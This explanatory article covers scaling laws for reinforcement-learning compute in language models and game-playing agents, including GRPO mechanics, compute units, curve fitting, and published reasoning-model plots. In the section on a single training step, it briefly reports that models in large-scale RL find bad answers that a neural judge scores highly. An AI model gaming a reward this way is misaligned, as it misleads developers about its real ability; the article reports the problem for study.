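# Fitted scaling curves for reinforcement learning compute in language models

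## How reinforcement learning of language models works and how its compute is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens of existing text through the network, and an optimiser adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows pretraining, the model produces its own answers to problems, an automatic check scores them, and the optimiser makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before giving a result, get much of their ability from RL.

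Reinforcement learning (RL) now uses a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. The paper also notes that RL compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3. Developers training at this scale fit a curve to performance against compute and use it to judge whether a longer run is worth the money. Interpreting the curve requires knowing how the training works and what the two axes measure.

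### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts. Khatri and colleagues draw 48 mathematics problems and sample 16 answers to each, so each update of the model uses 768 answers. A complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A checking program strips out the reasoning, compares the final result with the known solution and assigns a reward of +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Many other groups use 1 and 0. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against unit tests. These rewards are called verifiable because they come from a fixed rule. DeepSeek's researchers write in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because, in large-scale RL, models tend to find bad answers that such a judge scores highly.

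A reward alone gives the optimiser little information, because the model usually answers easy problems correctly. A more useful measure is the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than the model usually does on that problem. The older standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the usual score, or baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute because it uses the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt as the baseline instead of training a second network.

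Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. (Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same two numbers, because the division removes the scale.) Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, even the tokens of a false step in a solution that came out right. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

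Dividing by the standard deviation also gives very hard and very easy problems more influence on the model than those of medium difficulty. For example, if only 1 of the 16 answers is correct, its normalised advantage is +3.87. Some variants of GRPO omit the division for this reason, though Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of normalising and found that they performed similarly.

If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. Such a zero-variance prompt adds nothing to the gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the parameters, yet its rollouts use as much compute as any others. For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 16 independent answers all fail is 0.95^16, or 44 per cent. With 64 answers per problem, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, it falls below 4 per cent. A problem that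 the model solves 95 per cent of the time produces all-correct groups at the same rates, so zero-variance prompts become common again as the model masters its training set. Khatri and colleagues drop these prompts from the batch before the update. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, samples more prompts until the batch is full, which increases the compute needed for each batch, as Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

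### Clipping and stale answers

GRPO limits how far one batch can push the model by using clipping, a method it takes from PPO. For each token, the algorithm divides the probability under the current parameters by the probability under the parameters that produced the answer. Once this ratio leaves a band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token in a correct answer that began at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing after it reaches 0.12. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a tight band discards the gradient of many tokens, while a loose one can make training unstable. Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of itself, which requires an extra pass over every answer. ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues assembled from their experiments, omits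 this penalty.

Clipping is needed because the model has often changed slightly between generating an answer and learning from it. In RL the model is called the policy, and training is on-policy when the two versions are the same and off-policy when they differ. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512, so by the time the model trained on the last mini-batch, it had been updated 15 times since generating the answers. Asynchronous training goes further by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs only to generate answers and 16 only to update the model, and the trainers sent new parameters to the generators while answers were still in progress. They let the trainers run at most eight steps ahead, which worked best among the limits they tried.

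Training on answers sampled from an earlier version of the model can give worse results. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a model of 1.3 billion parameters on correct answers, sampling them either from the starting model or from the current model. The two methods did about equally well early in training. Later, when the current model differed substantially from the starting model, sampling from the current model gave clearly better results.

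### Units of RL compute

RL compute means the resources used in the RL stage alone. Researchers measure it in five different units, and a curve can change shape when the unit changes.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds of sampling and updating | Answers per step, their length, model size |
| Rollouts | Answers sampled | Length of the answers, model size |
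| Tokens | Text processed | Model size, the different costs of generating and updating |
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | Idle chips, slow generation, traffic between chips |
| GPU-hours | Chips multiplied by time | Type of chip, quality of the software |

Training steps are easy to report but hard to compare between runs, because the number of answers generated per step varies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained for 200 steps, each with 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. R1-Zero's run had 52 times as many steps but only 3.25 times as many answers (5.3 million against 1.6 million).

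Counting compute in rollouts removes this problem. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) write the budget as C = B_p × n × M, where B_p is the number of prompts per step, n the number of answers per prompt and M the number of steps. They prefer rollouts to tokens because nobody knows before a run how long the answers will be, so a developer cannot plan with a token budget. When they converted their results to tokens, their advice on dividing a budget stayed much the same, but this may not hold for other runs. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the actual lengths jumped. The average answer took more compute after that point than before it, but each answer still counts as one rollout.

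A count of floating-point operations (FLOP) reflects both sequence length and model size. By the usual approximation, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes 4, so training takes 6. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C = 6ND FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies small language models trained on chess, extends this count to RL. For T tokens of prompts and answers, generation takes 2NT, the pass through the reference copy another 2NT and the update 6NT, for a total of 10NT, or 8NT without a reference copy. For example, one update of a model with 8 billion parameters on 768 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, prompts included, takes 8 × (8 × 10^9) × (7.68 × 10^6), or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, including generation but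 without a reference copy.

By that formula, generation accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic, yet Khatri and colleagues gave it 64 of their 80 GPUs. The model has to generate an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused, whereas the update processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. FLOP and GPU-hours are therefore not proportional, and researchers choose between them according to their purpose. Shen and colleagues use FLOP because machine time depends on the engineering as well as the algorithm, though they grant that time is the better measure of real cost. Khatri and colleagues use GPU-hours. A change that only removes waiting improves a curve plotted against GPU-hours but doesn't affect one plotted against FLOP. GPU-hours also depend on the chip. R1-Zero took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800, and the longest run by Khatri and colleagues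 took the same number on the newer and faster GB200, so the two runs differ more in compute than the equal figures suggest.

### Logarithmic axes and the power law of pretraining

Almost all plots of this kind put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. If performance is on an ordinary vertical axis, a straight line on such a plot is a log-linear curve, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance. If that amount is 5 percentage points, the first step requires 9,000 extra GPU-hours to gain 5 points, and the second requires 90,000 for the same gain. The axis also compresses the end of a run, because the second half of the run's compute only doubles the total, and a doubling takes up 0.3 of the width of a tenfold step.

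The model for fitting curves in RL was pretraining, where the measured quantity is the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions of unseen text improve. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that the loss follows a power law. In its simplest form this is L = a/C^p, and if both axes are logarithmic it is a straight line with slope −p. Wolfe recounts that the trend held over eight orders of magnitude in compute. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in the study known as Chinchilla, and separated the effects of model size and data:

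L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale. For language, they estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and does not change the other two. The exponents depend on the data as well as the method. When Shen and colleagues fitted the same formula to models trained on chess games, they obtained 0.40 and 0.68.

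RL curves usually show the pass rate, the average share of sampled answers that are correct. The pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line against log compute, and Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve that levels off. Scaling laws for pretraining are also less reliable than their reputation suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that estimates based on small models were unreliable.

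### Fitting a curve and testing it

Fitting a curve means choosing its free parameters so that it passes as close as possible to the measured points, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared distances. A formula with three free parameters can closely follow almost any smooth rise. Two different formulas may both do so and then diverge beyond the last point, where a developer wants to use them. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for a forecast, and testing the curve on data not used in the fit gives stronger evidence.

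In pretraining, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits its laws to the five smallest models of the public Pythia family, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and checks them against the three largest, the biggest of which has 12 billion. In RL, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and compared it with what happened up to 100,000. The extrapolation factor is the compute at which the forecast is checked divided by the largest compute in the fit. For the RL run, it is 2.

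The measured forecast error depends a good deal on which data are left out of the fit. Shen and colleagues removed one model size at a time from their chess data, refitted everything and predicted the pass rates of the missing runs. The typical error was between 0.013 and 0.017 for each of the three smaller sizes and 0.048 for the largest, which has 680 million parameters. They take the 0.048 as their best estimate of the error in forecasts for bigger models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues predicted later training from earlier training and found that the forecast's reliability varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

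### Curves from one run and curves from many

The points on an RL plot can come from a single run. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 problems from their training collection for validation. Every 100 training steps, they sampled 16 answers to each problem and recorded the pass rate. This measurement takes substantial compute, since its 16,000 answers are about a fifth as many as the model generates for training over the same 100 steps, at 768 per step. Their longest run supplied only about 75 points, and these are not independent, because each checkpoint (a saved state of the model) is trained from the one before and carries over the effects of chance. To measure those effects, they ran the same recipe three times. The fitted final pass rate varied by at most 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error.

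In pretraining, a scaling law is fitted to points from many runs. The models in the Chinchilla study differed in size and amount of data, and the law describes how the results vary across them. Wolfe stresses that "scaling law" has a completely different definition in pretraining and in RL. The curve of a single RL run shows how results change with more compute when the model, problems and settings are fixed, while a curve through many runs can show the best result for a given budget when the developer can choose the settings again.

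Cheng, Xie and colleagues draw a curve of this second kind for RL. They trained with different numbers of answers per prompt, fitted a curve to each setting and took the upper edge of all the curves. Before fitting, they kept only the points where the validation reward first reached a higher band than any earlier point had. If they had used every checkpoint, the long runs would have dominated the fit with hundreds of closely related points, most of them worse than a result already available for less compute. In their plots, runs with few answers per prompt rise quickly and flatten early, while runs with more answers start slowly and overtake them. A developer who saw only a run that flattened early would conclude that more compute was useless, although the same compute under another setting would still have raised the pass rate.

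## Compute curves for agents that play games

Researchers fitted compute curves to game-playing agents several years before they did so for RL on language models. Much of the method carries over to language models, including the practice of fitting the upper edge of many runs. The fitted numbers don't, because most game-playing agents start from random parameters, without the knowledge that pretraining gives a language model. The hardest part of fitting curves to these agents was finding a measure of performance that rises smoothly enough to extrapolate.

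### Why average return jumps and stalls

A game-playing agent observes the state of the game, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. An episode is one full game, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected in it. Researchers usually report the mean return over many episodes. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use Starpilot to explain why this average is hard to extrapolate. In this side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns 1 point for every enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. A mean return of 5 or 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent with that skill needs little more to reach 15 or 20. Mean return therefore climbs slowly and then jumps, even if the agent learns at a steady pace. It can also stall while the agent improves at something that earns few points. In both cases, the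 shape of the curve depends on how the game's designer assigned the points.

### Elo ratings in board games

In two-player games, researchers can avoid points altogether and ask who wins. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating r such that the expected score of player i against player j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 points to 91 per cent. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that this rating is already a logarithm. If each player has a strength γ and the expected score is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j), then r = 400 log10 γ. An agent whose Elo rises by c points with every tenfold increase in compute has a strength proportional to C^(c/400). A log-linear curve in Elo is therefore a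 power law in playing strength.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, fitted compute curves to AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. A network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead to improve on them, and the network learns from the resulting games. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and rated them by running about 700 million matches, with perfect play set at zero on the rating scale.

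Each training run followed a rough S-shape. The upper edge of all the runs on a given board started flat, rose in a straight line, and flattened again at perfect play. Along the incline, agents gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 Elo, which corresponds to a win rate of 70 per cent. Jones gives this rate as roughly two-thirds and compares it with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins that game exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence. Neumann and Gros calculate that a two-thirds win rate would require strength to grow in direct proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), whereas Jones's data give an exponent of about 1.3.

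Jones could also vary the difficulty of the problem. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by about 118,000. Curves fitted only to small boards predicted the curves on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. The evidence comes from a single game with very simple rules, and Jones warns that the smoothness may be particular to Hex. (Jones also found that more search during play could replace some of the training.)

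Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, with six random seeds for each setting. In both games, strength grew as C^0.55, where C is compute. This is 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's slope. They could not explain the gap, but suggest that the cause may be the choice of game or that Jones varied network depth as well as width. When they trained every network long enough that compute was no longer the limit, strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago, where N is the number of parameters. Combining the two laws gives the best network size for a compute budget. If strength is proportional to both N^0.88 and C^0.55, then N is proportional to C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.62, so ten times the compute calls for about four times the parameters. The sizes of the best agents at each budget closely followed this relationship.

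The lines flattened for the largest networks because the agents were already close to perfect play. Neumann and Gros compared the agents on the plateau with a perfect Connect Four solver and found them within 10 Elo of it. They also tested whether the network's loss on solver-labelled positions could replace matches as a measure of playing strength, but the loss predicted strength poorly.

Elo has two weaknesses. It measures agents only against each other, so a rating alone doesn't show how well an agent plays. It also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones notes that this assumption fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings carry no information.

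### Measuring performance in compute

For the many games that have no opponent, Hilton and colleagues introduced intrinsic performance, the smallest amount of compute that a model of any size in a family needs to reach the same return. Suppose a mid-sized network can reach a mean return of 15 in Starpilot with 10^15 FLOP of training, and no other size can do it with less. Every agent that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, including an oversized network that used five times as much. Jumps in return disappear on this scale, because a range of returns that takes little extra compute to cross covers only a short interval.

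On this scale the upper edge of the runs is a straight line by definition, so its straightness is no evidence of a law. The empirical finding concerns the shape of the individual runs below it. Hilton and colleagues fitted

I^−β = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters and E the number of steps the agent has played. The formula matches the one that Kaplan and colleagues used for language models, with I^−β in place of the loss. Training compute is proportional to N × E, and at the best model size for each budget the two terms stay in a fixed ratio. It follows that E grows as N^(α_N/α_E), compute as N^(1 + α_N/α_E), and the best model size as C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E)). If the two exponents are equal, the best size grows as C^0.5, and ten times the compute should go into 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the play.

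For three games from Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels, the exponent for model size was between 0.40 and 0.65. For a one-against-one version of Dota 2, it was about 0.76. The Chinchilla study found about 0.50 for language, and Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give 0.5 everywhere. Their values are uncertain because they used snapshots from each run instead of training separately for each compute budget with its own learning-rate schedule. The formula also fitted only after they dropped the first part of training. They are more confident that the amount of training needed differs between tasks by orders of magnitude. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on a toy task of recognising handwritten digits.

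Nobody can know the intrinsic performance of a return that no model has yet reached, so developers cannot use the fitted law to predict what return a larger compute budget would produce. That prediction requires a performance measure that is itself smooth, and Hilton and colleagues found two. In CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power law. In Dota 2, they used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, which followed the expected trend except at the highest ratings, where they suspect their family of models was nearing its limit.

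### Reusing old experience

In value-based RL, a Q-network estimates the return that will follow each possible action, and the algorithm adjusts each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. The algorithm keeps past steps in a buffer and can train on them repeatedly, which gives it another way to use compute. The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of updates per new step of play.

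Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that the data needed to reach a given return fall towards a floor as σ rises:

D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^a

More updates per step reduce the data needed but generally increase the compute, so a developer can trade one for the other along a predictable curve. To forecast beyond their data, Rybkin and colleagues fitted the best number of updates per step, σ, as a power law in a combined budget, F = C + δD, where δ converts data into units of compute. They did not extrapolate the return because they regard it as too arbitrary and uneven. The fit extended well to the two largest budgets, which they had held out.

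Their study kept model size fixed. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes how simply adding parameters can make value-based agents worse, and proposes training the network by classification instead of regression. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) used architectures that cope with larger sizes and added a term (c/N)^d to the formula for D. Across four simulated control tasks, the average error in the predicted data requirement was 10.0 per cent for the combinations of σ and N used in the fit, 14.9 per cent for combinations between them and 18.0 per cent for combinations beyond them. Increasing σ alone took 26 per cent more data on average than increasing both in the fitted proportions, and increasing N alone took 11 per cent more.

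Fu and colleagues also found that settings tuned on a small model can be wrong for a large one. Large batches made small networks worse on data they had not trained on, because these networks were fitting their own poor estimates more precisely. Large networks produced better estimates and benefited from large batches. However, keeping the batch size chosen for the smallest budget required only 3 per cent more data.

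### Tournaments for single-player games

In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) applied Elo ratings to games without an opponent. They reserved 1,024 versions of each game for evaluation and ran a simulated tournament. For each version, the agent with the higher return beat the other, and equal returns counted as half a win each. They converted the win rates to Elo ratings and set a random player's rating to 0. A win by 1 point counts as much as a win by 50, which removes most of the unevenness in the scoring.

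The two games were Starpilot and Craftax. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed Craftax as a benchmark that requires deep exploration, long-term planning and memory, and found that existing exploration methods made little progress on it. Zheng and colleagues trained their agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which, like PPO, learns to estimate the expected return and uses that estimate as a baseline.

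They first tuned the learning rate and batch size, trying seven values of each on four model sizes at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP. The best result in a noisy grid is often due to luck, so they resampled the random seeds 1,000 times, recorded the best settings each time and fitted a power law to all of them. The best batch size grew with compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. They then used laws fitted up to 10^16 FLOP to choose settings for 10^17 FLOP. These settings reached a mean return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the grid, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8.

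Zheng and colleagues used settings from these laws to train a range of model sizes at each of six compute budgets, ten times each. They measured size in FLOP per frame of the game, so compute is size multiplied by the number of frames. At each budget they fitted a parabola to Elo against the logarithm of size and took its peak as the best size. Between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, the best size grew with compute C as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, near the lower end of the range that Hilton and colleagues found for Procgen. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.7 times as large and is trained on about 3.7 times as many frames.

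In a test of these laws at 10^18 FLOP, the predicted size for Starpilot was 31 per cent too large, yet agents of that size scored only 8 Elo below the best. For Craftax, the predicted size was within 3 per cent of the best size, but agents of that size scored 25 Elo below the best, which suggests that differences this small are partly noise.

The height of the peaks gave the performance curve. For Starpilot it is

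Elo = 241 log10 C − 3186

and for Craftax the slope is 224 and the constant −1987. A lead of 241 Elo means a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−241/400)), or 80 per cent. An agent with ten times the compute, at the best size for its budget, should therefore get the higher return in about four out of five pairings. Doubling the compute is worth 73 Elo, or a win rate of 60 per cent. Both slopes are close to the 220 Elo that Neumann and Gros measured in board games.

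Each line is fitted to five compute budgets, the largest of them 10^17 FLOP. Zheng and colleagues tested the lines at 10 and 100 times that compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues extrapolated their language-model run by a factor of 2.

| Compute | Game | Forecast Elo | Measured Elo | Forecast minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| 10^18 FLOP | Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
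| 10^19 FLOP | Starpilot | 1,393 | 1,312 | +80 |
| 10^19 FLOP | Craftax | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

At 10^18 FLOP the errors have opposite signs, as one would expect from noise. At 10^19 both forecasts are about 80 Elo too high, so an agent as strong as the forecast would win 61 per cent of its pairings against the real one. Craftax gives more reason for doubt, because agents of the predicted size gained only 123 Elo between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, little more than half of what the fitted slope implies. The curve may be starting to bend, or the settings may no longer have been optimal. Zheng and colleagues had enough compute to train only one model size at the largest budget, so one cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

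The same run scored 54.0 per cent on Craftax, where the previous published best was 20.6 per cent. It used 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent used 4 billion, so the comparison does not show that the new agent learns more from each frame. Zheng and colleagues say that they were optimising for compute efficiency rather than data efficiency.

They also fitted a straight line to mean return against log compute. The line matched the data in Starpilot but extrapolated worse than Elo did, and it did not match the data in Craftax. This is good evidence against log-linear forecasts of return, but they did not try an S-shaped curve, which might have done better. They acknowledge that Elo also has a practical drawback. A forecast of 1,393 Elo gives the odds of beating other agents in the same tournament, but not the return, which is what matters in some applications.

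### Where larger models do worse

All these laws assume that the best model size grows steadily with compute, but in some games it doesn't. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in Checkers and Oware, Elo rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to the games' structure. Many different games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became more accurate on late positions and less accurate on early ones, which matter more for the result.

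In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues saw the order of two model sizes reverse twice. The larger model was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. They trace this to a rule of the game. On most levels the agent must defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but on the first level the door is always open. That door is inside a mountain and reaching it is harder than fighting, so the agents learned to fight before they learned to reach it. At around 3 × 10^14 FLOP they learned to reach the door, which earns more, and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another did not require extra capacity, and the smaller model had the advantage of seeing more frames for the same compute.

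Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described in RL agents. An agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from next. Once it is good at one thing, it collects mostly data about that thing, which weakens the signal for learning anything else. Performance then passes through a series of plateaus as the agent learns one thing at a time, even when learning several together would be faster. The changes in success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues still call it a conjecture, and they did not test whether another algorithm would avoid the reversal.

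They therefore argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment, since the curve depends on how the rewards and rules interact with the learning algorithm. Their Craftax fits left out the budget of 10^14 FLOP because the best model was smaller at 3 × 10^14 FLOP than at 10^14. A developer with only those two budgets would have concluded that the best model shrinks as compute grows, and could have discovered the mistake only by training with more compute.

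## The log-linear plots published with reasoning models

Since September 2024, several companies have announced reasoning models with a plot of accuracy against RL compute or the number of RL steps. In several of these plots, the points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The plots are valuable evidence about large RL runs because the companies train at a scale that few open studies can afford. But they are hard to check because the companies leave out numbers needed to fit a curve.

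### OpenAI's o1 plot

The first plot appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Its two panels show o1's pass@1 on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The left panel plots pass@1 against train-time compute, and the right against test-time compute, which the trained model uses to reason about each question. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points rise steadily in both panels.

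OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but a reader can still estimate the ratio between two points. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, does so in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). By his reading, pass@1 rises from about 33 to 66 per cent as training compute grows a hundredfold, which is 16.5 points per tenfold. (The test-time panel is about twice as steep.)

The announcement doesn't state the unit of compute, the size of the model, or whether the points are checkpoints of one run or the results of separate runs. A developer could use a line through checkpoints to help decide whether to extend a run, or a line through separate runs to help budget for the next model.

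The training panel also doesn't show how long the model reasoned at each point. If its answers grew longer during training, some of the rise in score comes from extra test-time compute. OpenAI reports a final score of 74.4 per cent for o1 on the 2024 exams, about 8 points above Ord's reading of the highest point on the training panel. More training or longer reasoning could explain the difference.

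### What the training axis measures

"Train-time compute" could mean all the compute that went into o1 or only the RL stage. OpenAI's wording points to RL, since its post attributes gains to "more reinforcement learning (train-time compute)". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used in AI, reaches the same conclusion from a similar chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3, the successor to o1. The earliest version of o1 on that chart has one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scores around 25 per cent on AIME. If the axis included pretraining, a model with so little total training compute would probably fail at AIME. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from pretraining runs it had barely started.

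The argument is convincing, since OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored only 9.3 per cent on the 2024 exams despite a full pretraining run. Still, Epoch AI concedes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI counts the compute. The count may leave out failed runs, the experiments that led to the recipe, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions before RL begins. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra got scores comparable to o1's with an RL stage that used less than 1 per cent of its base model's pretraining compute, but Nvidia had first trained it on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A plot of scores against RL compute alone would make that model look far more efficient than it was.

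Estimates of the size of the RL stage differ even for DeepSeek, which disclosed more than most. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, about 20 per cent of pretraining, whereas Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero at 3.75 per cent. The estimates concern different models and units, but a factor of five is more than half the distance between 1 and 10 on a log axis and would visibly move a point.

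### The claims for o3 and Grok 4

OpenAI showed the o3 chart in a livestream in April 2025, and according to Epoch AI the presenters gave no further details. In Ord's reading of the chart, o1's points cover three orders of magnitude of training compute and o3's cover one more. Accuracy on a different version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over the whole range, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the slope of the o1 plot.

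The claim that o3 had ten times as much RL compute comes from OpenAI alone. In its written announcement, OpenAI (2025) reports "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini, AI models that think with images* reports that researchers at the press conference cited more than ten times the training compute of previous versions. Epoch AI thinks the figure almost certainly refers to RL.

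OpenAI's sentence makes the o3 part of the line harder to interpret, because if o3 also reasoned for ten times as long on the exam, its higher scores can't all be credited to training. OpenAI also didn't disclose in the announcement whether o1 and o3 started from the same pretrained model. A better starting model would raise o3's scores even if RL's contribution were unchanged.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with smooth gains over more than ten times the compute used before. The accompanying chart plots pass@1 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, against an axis labeled only "Compute". The axis has no units or stated scale, so readers can't calculate a slope in points per tenfold increase in compute.

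Statements around the launch of Grok 4 use different baselines. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying that training grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another to Grok 4. It also reports xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba's claim that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model.

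Musk's tenfold figure fits the RL stage alone and can't easily refer to total training compute. Ord describes a chart from the launch video that shows Grok 4 using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If Grok 3 had the same pretraining compute and a tenth of the RL compute, its total would be 1.1 times the pretraining compute and Grok 4's would be 2 times, an increase of only about 1.8 times. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, but this isn't an independent check because it rests partly on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

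### Muse Spark and other releases of 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) measures RL compute in steps. Meta reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data. A second plot shows accuracy on held-out tasks, which Meta claims improves smoothly but doesn't describe as log-linear. Steps are a poor measure of compute here because Meta penalised long reasoning and the length of the answers changed during training.

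Meta included pass@16 because some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, pass@1 would rise while pass@16 stayed flat, because 16 attempts would have found those solutions even before training. Both rose, and Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing diversity in its reasoning.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Meta measured pass@16 on problems that the model was training on, so some of the growth may be specific to those problems. Pass@16 is also very sensitive to small changes in the pass rate on hard problems. If attempts are independent, a problem with a pass rate of 1 per cent has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.99^16, or 15 per cent, while a problem with a pass rate of 5 per cent has a pass@16 of 56 per cent. A model can therefore gain 41 points of pass@16 on a problem that it could already solve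 occasionally.

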